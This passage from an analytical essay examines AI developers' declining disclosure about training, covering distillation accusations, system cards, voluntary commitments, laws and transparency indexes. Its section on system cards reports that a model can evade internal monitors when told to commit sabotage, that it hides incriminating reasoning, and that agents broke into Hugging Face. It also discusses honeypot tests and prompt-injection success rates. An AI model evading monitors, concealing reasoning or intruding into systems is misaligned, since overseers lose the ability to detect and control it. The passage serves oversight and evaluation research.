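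This is good evidence that a developer who shows its model's reasoning gives competitors a lot they can use. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reasoning, because DeepSeek did not train a third copy on answers or summaries alone. But OpenAI clearly believed that the reasoning mattered. In the January 2025 Reddit session where Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, its product chief, Kevin Weil, wrote that showing the whole chain of thought would lead to competitive distillation. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI had used the broader phrase "competitive advantage", so Weil's comment supports Willison's reading.

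### The accusations

Soon after R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

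Sun found the denial as convincing as any publication could make it. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure it was true, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the recipe could work without such copying. As a further test, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1 was released, so its training data couldn't have included o1's reasoning. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The test shows that a model can learn to reason without copying o1, but it doesn't establish that R1 learned that way.

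OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using distillation to train R1's successor, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees get around its access restrictions through third-party services that hid the source of their requests, The News reported. OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. Google published a report on distillation the same day, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee in April.

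On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) breaks down these figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Aim, according to Anthropic |
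|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and chain-of-thought data |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agents' coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of the total. If each exchange produced one training example, they would equal about a fifth of the set that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, enough to help a new model but not to build one. These figures come from the accusers' records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing with these companies and pressing Washington to treat them as a threat. On the other hand, two rival American companies described similar behaviour within two weeks, and Anthropic gave totals that would embarrass it if they proved false.

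Anthropic conceded that distillation is a legitimate and common way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. It complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence. Just Security, a law and policy website, says DeepSeek in effect used Claude as a reward model, asking it to grade another model's answers. A grader can be useful without revealing any of its reasoning. MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest, targeted coding and tool use, and customers have to see the code to use it.

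OpenAI hid o1's reasoning four months before R1 and seventeen months before the memo, so neither can explain the original decision, though they can help explain why OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden and why others followed.

### From raw reasoning to summaries

In early 2025 developers seemed to be moving towards showing more. R1 displayed its full reasoning. In February, OpenAI made the summaries for its o3-mini model more detailed, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its full reasoning visible. But by May, Anthropic was using a smaller model to summarise the longer chains of thought of its Claude 4 models, though it estimated in their system card that only about 5% were long enough to need it. The same month, Google began showing developers summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the raw text they had been able to see.

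Anthropic and Google both showed raw reasoning at first, then cut back within months of R1, when everyone in the field could read how well imitation worked. The timing suggests they were worried about copying, although a summary is also easier to read than pages of reasoning.

OpenAI still offers its models' reasoning in summarised form. In 2026 Willison updated his software so that developers could see these summaries from most of OpenAI's reasoning models. Afridi and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 lets customers set how much reasoning effort it puts into a question and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response.

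Developers' descriptions of the training itself have barely changed. The GPT-5 system card (2025) uses almost the same sentence as the o1 card to say that models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is slightly more specific, mentioning reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but gives no quantities.

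The European training summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 add only a little information, about data generated by other models, because the template doesn't cover rewards or the number of training steps. Anthropic's upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models covers pretraining and post-training together, and the company has not said how the compute is divided between them.

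## From research paper to system card

OpenAI's account of how its reasoning models learn has hardly changed since o1, but the kind of document it publishes with a new model has changed since GPT-3. GPT-3 came with a research paper. GPT-4 came with a technical report that had a system card attached, and GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 came with a system card but no technical report. People read a system card, unlike a research paper, to find out whether a model is dangerous and what the developer has done about it. A developer can write hundreds of pages on that without explaining how it made the model.

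### The model card and its successor

The model card is older than GPT-3. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model should come with a short document showing how well it works in different conditions. They had in mind systems used in policing, medicine, education and hiring, where a good average score can hide poor results for one group of people. Their cards therefore break test scores down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They wrote example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments. They meant a card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

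*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of the original model card, which include training data but not computation. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that training data might be proprietary, and in that case asked only for basic facts about the groups of people it covered. A developer could therefore complete a model card properly and still disclose far less about training than OpenAI did for GPT-3. This did little harm while the card accompanied a full research paper. DeepMind attached model cards to its Gopher and Chinchilla papers, for example, and readers could find details such as the number of layers in the papers themselves.

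OpenAI used the name "system card" in 2022, a year before GPT-4, for a document about its image generator DALL·E 2. It was meant to describe the whole product, including the filters and usage rules around the model. This can be useful when two products share a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its latest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The two would have identical entries in a table of parameters and training data, but Anthropic considers only Fable safe enough for general use.

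Developers use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many model cards discuss the system and many system cards discuss the model. Google has kept the older name, "model card", for its short documents. Its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) contrasts them with technical reports, which it compares to academic papers, and refers readers to those reports for more detail.

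### How much of a card covers training

The section on data and training in the web version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 110 words, not counting its heading or a note about comparing test scores. That is 0.3% of the text (about 745 of 247,576 characters), including the appendices OpenAI added later in September.

The section contains no quantities. The GPT-3 paper gives 71 training figures in its architecture and data mixture tables alone, seven for each of the eight models and three for each of the five data sources. Those two tables would fit on one page, so a document's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses about training.

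OpenAI also mentions training elsewhere in the Astra card, so 0.3% is a little too low. For example, it says it built protections for users under 18 into post-training and trained Astra against an automated attacker to make the model harder to manipulate. But these passages are about safety training and don't give amounts of data or computation either.

The contents pages allow a rough comparison with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table measures each part from its starting page to the starting page of the next part, so a part that fills half a page can count as a full page.

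| Part | GPT-6 Astra card | Gemini 4 Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 page | 1 page |
| Resistance to misuse | 4 pages | 8 pages |
| Tests for capabilities that could help people cause serious harm | Starts on page 71 | 34 pages |
| Alignment and loss of control | 23 pages | At least 29 pages |
| Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | 28 pages | No separate part |

In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google put the page on training in a chapter called "Safety and Security Mitigations", next to filters and account bans, and treated training as another safeguard. Google has a separate model card for Gemini 4 Argon, where it could also describe the architecture and data.

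Anthropic writes the longest system cards, but they still omit the kind of training details that earlier papers gave. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong. When Anthropic released the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* described the system card as lengthy but listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

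#### Shorter statements and cross-references

The training section in OpenAI's system cards has recently become less informative. In December 2025, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the data for GPT-5.2 in a 43-word sentence that listed the same sources as the GPT-5 card. The *GPT-5.5* card had the same kind of list in April 2026. For Astra, in September, the sentence was 23 words long, and "diverse datasets" replaced the list of sources.

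OpenAI's European summary for Astra still covers the same kinds of source as the list, and in more detail, but a reader of the card has to know that the summary exists.

Google instead keeps the training section short by referring readers to an earlier card. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the entries for architecture, training data and data processing all point to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which the newer model is based. Google's European summary states that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model and that the rest of the family builds on it. These documents explain how the models are related, but not what Google did to turn Gemini 3 Pro into a better model three months later.

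Only the leading developers have shifted from writing about training to writing about safety. Most others still describe how their model works and neglect its dangers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for different kinds of information. More than 90% included the technical categories, while the categories most important for safety often appeared in fewer than half. The paper recorded whether a category was present, not how much a card said about it, so "diverse datasets" might count as information on data.

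### What fills the other pages

Much of a modern system card reports tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer decides in advance what level of ability would be alarming, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. The first step is to imagine how someone could use the model to do harm. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on severe risks, Google looked for realistic scenarios in which the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It relied on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

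GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. This means that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model's files, isolating the model more strictly and monitoring all its internal work. It required these safeguards even for its own staff.

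Alignment assessments, which take up more space each year, test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it could do otherwise. OpenAI gave Astra difficult hacking problems that each included a honeypot, a planted chance to do something it shouldn't, and checked whether it declined. OpenAI also re-ran more than 54,000 tasks from its engineers' work in a simulation. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

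Developers also report what outsiders found. OpenAI included evaluations of Astra's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The institute also tested how easily people can monitor Astra. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) included findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare that matters. Anthropic corrected these findings the day after publication to match the latest version of Eleos's own report.

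Some of the results need interpretation even when they are exact. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material that the model reads. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold improvement. But an attacker can try many times. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be

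1 − (share resisted)^n

For 100 attempts, that is 98% at the old rate and 19% at the new one. Neither figure is a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has defences besides the model. But they show why a score close to 100% can leave a serious risk.

System cards also change after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had removed a misleading chart from Astra's card, added results for other models, and corrected Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. These changes make the card more accurate, but people who cite it have to say which version they read.

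System cards vary in depth between companies. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model a light read by his standards and complained that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic puts in its cards.

### Reading the tests without the training

For someone deciding how to treat a new model, most of this is more useful than what OpenAI published about GPT-3. A hospital or a government needs to know that Astra can break into well-protected systems, and couldn't have worked that out from the number of layers. Training compute might even mislead them, because Anthropic has built record-setting models with less of it than outsiders assumed. The cards also include unfavorable findings, such as OpenAI's report that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to commit sabotage.

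Whether a model will behave the same way outside a test depends partly on what it practised in training. If OpenAI had trained Astra on situations much like the honeypot, Astra's good result would show that it had learned to handle honeypots, but would be much weaker evidence that it respects limits in general. Exam questions in GPT-4's training data posed the same problem, though the stakes were lower.

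Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and how the honeypot test related to the training and to the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, was better from the start because half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Readers can therefore judge whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks.

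To interpret Astra's alignment tests, readers need missing information about which behaviours the developer rewarded, what kinds of examples it used, and how closely those examples resemble the tests. They don't need the model's parameter count. The GPT-3 paper included none of these training details, as it described a model with no comparable safety training. Readers would therefore gain little from restoring the 2020 tables but a great deal from a few pages on post-training.

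Training details matter most when a model may be able to hide what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things there. If monitors flag less misbehaviour, Astra could be behaving better, or its reasoning could be giving them less to find. *GPT-6 Astra*, another review on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour as good news when it may be a warning sign. It also disputes how confident OpenAI can be that the model isn't concealing messages in ordinary text. OpenAI hasn't seen any, but that is weaker evidence than showing that the model can't conceal them. Knowing how OpenAI graded the reasoning during training, if it did, would help to determine whether Astra is behaving better or revealing less, though it might not settle the question.

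A model can also inherit behaviour from another model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train new models on older models' text or judgements, and a company that adopts a new model can't tell whether the model's refusal habits or values came from an older one. The paper is about open-weight models, but closed ones have the same problem. In its European summary for Astra, OpenAI named three older GPT models that generated training data, but it left them out of the training section of the system card.

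### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers wrote about risk partly because of government encouragement. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to publish a report with each significant new model. The reports were to cover the model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, along with safety tests, the results of adversarial testing, and effects on society such as bias. The companies did not commit to disclosing a model's size, its training compute or a list of its data sources.

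They also applied only to models more powerful than the current frontier, and only until regulation covered much the same issues. The first condition seemed harmless in 2023, when it was fairly clear which models were the strongest, but it became important once companies were releasing several models a year with different strengths.

Sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to be open about how it applied the framework. A company could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit, but it was still supposed to share that information with trusted bodies, such as its home government. The main text didn't ask for training details, and the exception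 is broad enough to cover almost all of them.

### Missing and late documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that there was still no card. Google said it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", as it had said a week earlier. Google published the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), on April 16, about three weeks after the release.

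The card was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was inaccurate, and promised a fuller technical report when the final version of the model became generally available. That report was out by late June, and it describes the architecture, the chips and the safety tests in much more detail than the card.

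In August, about sixty British parliamentarians from different parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the governments and outside groups that had tested each model. The first request was central to the dispute because, if "experimental" and "preview" versions don't count as deployed, a company can have a model in wide use for months before a report is due. The parliamentarians had the better argument, since users face the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

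Google has since published its model cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card November 18, 2025, the day of the model's release. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google says it has included more essential information than in earlier cards and hopes that more detail on the training dataset will help developers. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), and to the public on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The model card and a post by two Google researchers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa 2026), are also dated October 13, so the public had documentation on the first day it could use the model.

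OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model, so there would be no separate card. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since GPT-4.1 was weaker overall than o3, whose card it published two days later, and a weaker model adds less risk. The decision also fit one reading of the White House commitments. But the commitments had named GPT-4 as an example of the frontier, and GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4. The larger problem is that OpenAI decided for itself which of its models counted as frontier, and published no tests at launch that would let anyone check the decision. In May it opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1.

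By late 2026, OpenAI had stopped relying on this distinction. Its *Deployment safety* site covers models other than its leading one, with documents for an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, and a card for an image classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has many sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a section on training under the same title as before. OpenAI's documents cover more than they used to, but they don't describe training more fully.

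Meta released the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, with a blog post and a model card, but no research paper like those for the first three generations. Developers lost the long explanations of data filtering and of what Meta had tried. But the card includes figures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leave out of documents many times longer.

| Item | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
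|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | About 40 trillion | About 22 trillion |
| H100 chip-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
| Compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row is calculated from the others. It is consistent with the chip-hours if the chips ran at about a quarter of their top speed, which is plausible. Readers can therefore check Meta's figures against each other, as they could with GPT-3's. A developer can give these numbers in a few lines of a model card, without writing a research paper.

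### From promises to law

Europe and California have since turned parts of these promises into rules, keeping the emphasis on risk. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The code includes a form for the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and developers must give parts of that documentation to companies that build on the model. The code encourages developers to consider making the documentation public but doesn't require them to.

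The code also calls for developers of models with systemic risk to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the risks and safeguards. It calls for them to publish summaries of that report and of their safety framework if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary of training content is a separate duty.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than they release it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets. If they violate the law, they face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law expressly allows developers to put all this in a system card or model card, which gives the existing format legal standing.

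| Measure | Public information about risk | Public information about training |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, safety tests | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Framework for severe risks and how the company applies it | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where necessary | Summary of training content |
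| SB 53 (2025) | Safety framework, risk assessments, role of outside evaluators | None |

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about training data, but they do so in a different document. None of these rules requires a developer to describe its training and its safety tests together, though readers would need that to interpret the tests.

SB 53 may also reach fewer models than its drafters expected. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic could legally have released them in California without a transparency report.

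## How auditors have measured the decline

Several research teams have tried to measure developers' disclosure by checking their documents against a fixed list of subjects or questions. A fixed list makes it harder to pick only the examples that suit an argument. But the teams studied different developers in different years and used different standards for what counts as disclosure, so nobody can combine their results into a single trend line.

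### OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Xu and Mustafaraj cover the period of the largest drop, but only for OpenAI. They read nine of the company's documents on four models, from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and several versions of its usage policies. They sorted the contents into nine subjects and considered, for each, how complete and easy to understand the information was and whether OpenAI showed awareness of the effects on society.

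| Subject | Change from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Organisation and staff | Clearer; a list of authors grew into three pages of credits |
| Development process | Clearer up to GPT-3, then a sharp drop |
| Release decisions | Less clear; OpenAI explained its reasons fully only for GPT-2 |
| Limitations | Clearer |
| Measures to reduce risks in the model | Clearer, but with few details |
| Explaining how the model reaches its answers | More discussion, but superficial |
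| Intended uses | Clearer |
| Monitoring of use | Clearer |
| Effects on society | Clearer, but with little real-world evidence |

OpenAI disclosed less about the development process, which includes data, training and the resources used, while its discussion of limitations grew from about a page and a half of the GPT-3 paper (3.6%) to a 17-page account of safety problems in the GPT-4 report (36%). An auditor who gave each report a single grade could have missed the drop in disclosure about development, because OpenAI was writing more about most other subjects.

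These findings are judgements from close reading, and the subjects judged are broad. For example, Xu and Mustafaraj consider GPT-2's paper sufficiently detailed about architecture and training, although it omits the training compute and the number of tokens. The drop in disclosure may also look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI published no full paper on GPT-3.5.

### Open models, release by release

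Islam and Zaman used a more exact method on a different group of developers. They scored 41 model entries from 17 families on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, called indicators. The sample includes only models that people can download, so it leaves out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and covers Google only through Gemma, its open-weight family. The results therefore can't show whether the leading closed developers became more secretive.

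The indicators cover how the developer acquired and processed the data, what the data contains, the compute, the training method, any earlier models the new one derives from, and overlap between training data and tests. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.2, and the other 14, whose developers also released training code and enough information to rebuild the data, averaged 16.1. Part of that gap results from how the models were grouped, because releasing code and data placed a model in the second group and also earned it points.

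Islam and Zaman compared each entry with the next one in its family, making 24 comparisons across ten families. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later entries lost credit on 38 indicators and gained it on 28. The table shows the changes behind some of these scores.

| Comparison | Score | Credit gained | Credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 10 to 6 | Use of customers' data, languages, compute provider | Ways of acquiring data, public datasets, all three processing indicators, training time, hardware |
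| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 6 to 8 | All three processing indicators, hardware | Use of customers' data, languages |
| DeepSeek-V2 to V3 | 6 to 5 | Hardware | Processing methods and their purpose |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 5 to 4 | None | Hardware |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Flash | 4 to 3 | None | Earlier models it derives from |
| OLMo 2 to OLMo 3 | 17 to 17 | Crawler, kinds of content, hardware | Training compute, compute provider, earlier models it derives from |

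Meta's disclosure fell and then partly recovered. Llama 2 lost credit on seven of the ten indicators that Llama 1 had met five months earlier. Llama 3.1 lacks the credit Llama 1 received for disclosing data acquisition methods, public datasets and training time. Its only gain over Llama 1 is credit for disclosing the compute provider.

DeepSeek's scores fell more slowly. Its first three entries all scored 6, and each of the next three scored a point less than the one before. V4-Flash earned credit only for disclosing the amount of data, the stages of training and their objectives. The scores leave out post-training, so DeepSeek got no credit for its detailed account of R1's reinforcement learning, which it published while its pretraining scores were falling.

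Two models can get the same total score while disclosing different things. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, both score 17, but the documentation for OLMo 3 is less useful for estimating the energy used in training and more useful for finding out what kinds of text the model learned from.

Across all 24 comparisons, the net loss was ten indicators, or less than half an indicator per comparison. Six of the ten families ended with a lower score than they started with, two with a higher score and two with the same score. Llama and Microsoft's small-model family, Phi, together account for 18 of the 38 losses and 14 of the 28 gains. This is evidence of a modest and uneven decline, and a different set of families could have given a different balance of losses and gains.

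#### What the scoring leaves out

The standards are strict. Meta stated that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it got no credit for disclosing compute because it did not explain how it had measured or estimated the total. Only two of the 41 entries met the compute indicator. None met the indicator on overlap between training and test data, which required an overlap figure for every test of the model's abilities.

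Some losses may also reflect poor cross-referencing. A new model lost credit if its developer filtered the data the same way as before but did not say so. Islam and Zaman also scored every model on the documents available in 2026, so developers had more time to add to the documentation for older models.

The choice of models could hide part of the decline, because a model normally needed a technical report or research paper from its developer to enter the sample. Llama 4 came out without one and is not among the 41 entries. A sample chosen this way will tend to miss when a developer stops writing reports.

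Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT to extract evidence and suggest scores, then both checked every score. The second checker could see the existing answers, so the study doesn't measure how often two people working independently would have agreed. This matters because the net change is ten indicators out of several hundred decisions, and scoring disagreements could affect a difference that small.

### Why the Transparency Index rose and fell

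The best-known scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have published three times. It rates companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. About a third cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute, and the rest cover the finished model and its use. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

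The Index's first edition came out seven months after the GPT-4 report, so the Index has no scores for GPT-3, Gopher or PaLM and can't measure the drop in disclosure that followed them.

#### The rise in 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies on the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024. Its team searched for public information in the first year, but in the second it asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that these 14 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of its 21-point rise.

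Companies supplied the new information because researchers asked for it, sometimes long after a model's release, and it then became public. Three companies submitted the same model in both years. The score for AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75, Llama 2's from 54 to 60, and GPT-4's from 48 to 49. OpenAI's one addition was about detecting AI-generated text and revealed nothing more about GPT-4's training.

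#### The fall in 2025

For 2025 the team kept nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. For instance, a company could no longer earn a point by describing a model's abilities in general terms, and had to list the abilities it had trained for after pretraining. A few became easier, because a company could earn credit by explaining that a supplier held the information.

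Five companies also left the Index after 2024, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined. The five that left had averaged about 63 points, and the four that joined averaged about 22. The table gives the scores of the nine companies that appeared in both editions, and their 2023 scores where available.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
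| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55 | 49 |

Among the companies scored in both years, the average fell by six points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole, so most of the published fall came from changes in which companies were scored. The six-point fall combines large gains at IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, with losses at the other seven, whose average fell from 54 to 39.

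The source of the evidence also affects the scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) found that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The team prepared reports for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Reports by companies averaged 54 points, and those by the team averaged 25. The team gives two explanations for the gap. Companies can supply facts that outsiders could not find, and companies that decline to take part may be more secretive anyway.

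Companies could also respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the average by 9.7 points. Anthropic's score fell by five points between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the company went from preparing its own report to commenting on one the team had prepared. This change in procedure could easily account for a loss that small. Meta's loss of 29 points is harder to explain this way, because Meta prepared its own report both times.

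Mistral's score fell the most, but the two years covered different models. Mistral submitted the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024, and the team scored the closed Medium 3 in 2025. Mistral 7B's results also show how much a score depends on the questions and sources used. In 2024 it earned 15 of the 32 points for data, labour, compute and other inputs, while Islam and Zaman gave it one point out of 24. They relied mainly on Mistral's technical report, whereas the Index used answers Mistral supplied. The 2024 indicators also covered the people who label data, and companies could earn points on these by stating that they used no outside workers.

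#### Like-for-like losses

The Index's strongest evidence of decline comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 but answered it less fully, or not at all, in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of GPT-4's computing power, but named no provider for o3. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, but disclosed neither figure for its next model. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total chip-hours.

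Changes in the indicators or the companies don't explain these losses. Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that stopped disclosing some information, but they don't count how many answers disappeared or improved, so it's unclear how common such losses were.

### Data and compute

In the 2024 edition, companies earned 51% of the points for compute, up from 17% in 2023, and 34% of the points for data, up from 20%. Their score for giving outsiders access to the data fell from 20% to 7%. In 2025 they averaged 26% for compute, 31% for how they acquired data and 15% for the data's properties, such as its size and languages. The indicators had changed too much to treat the 2025 figures as a continuation of the earlier trend, so comparing companies within 2025 is safer.

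| Company and model | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 13 companies | 31% | 15% | 26% |

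OpenAI's 8% is one point out of 12. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that the company earned the point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI also quoted a sentence from o3's system card about "rigorous filtering" of the data, but the scorers gave no credit because the sentence did not describe the filters. The entries for the amount of data, its languages, the training compute and the training time are all "Not disclosed".

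The low scores mostly reflect the companies' decisions not to disclose information, and the team is unlikely to have missed much that was public. Google said it did not disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon said the same for 33. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model, including data and experiments, at $10 million, which is small by the standards of the leading developers. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about the models that probably used the most compute. A rise in average disclosure can therefore come entirely from companies with small models.

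A company also earns points for disclosing a figure even if the figure is wrong. In the 2024 edition, Writer reported training on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours, and using 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. The larger number is probably right, because it implies that the chips ran at about 40% of their top speed, while the smaller one implies an unlikely 80%. Writer still deserves credit for disclosing these figures, because readers could find the mistake only by comparing them.

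### Which developers disclose less

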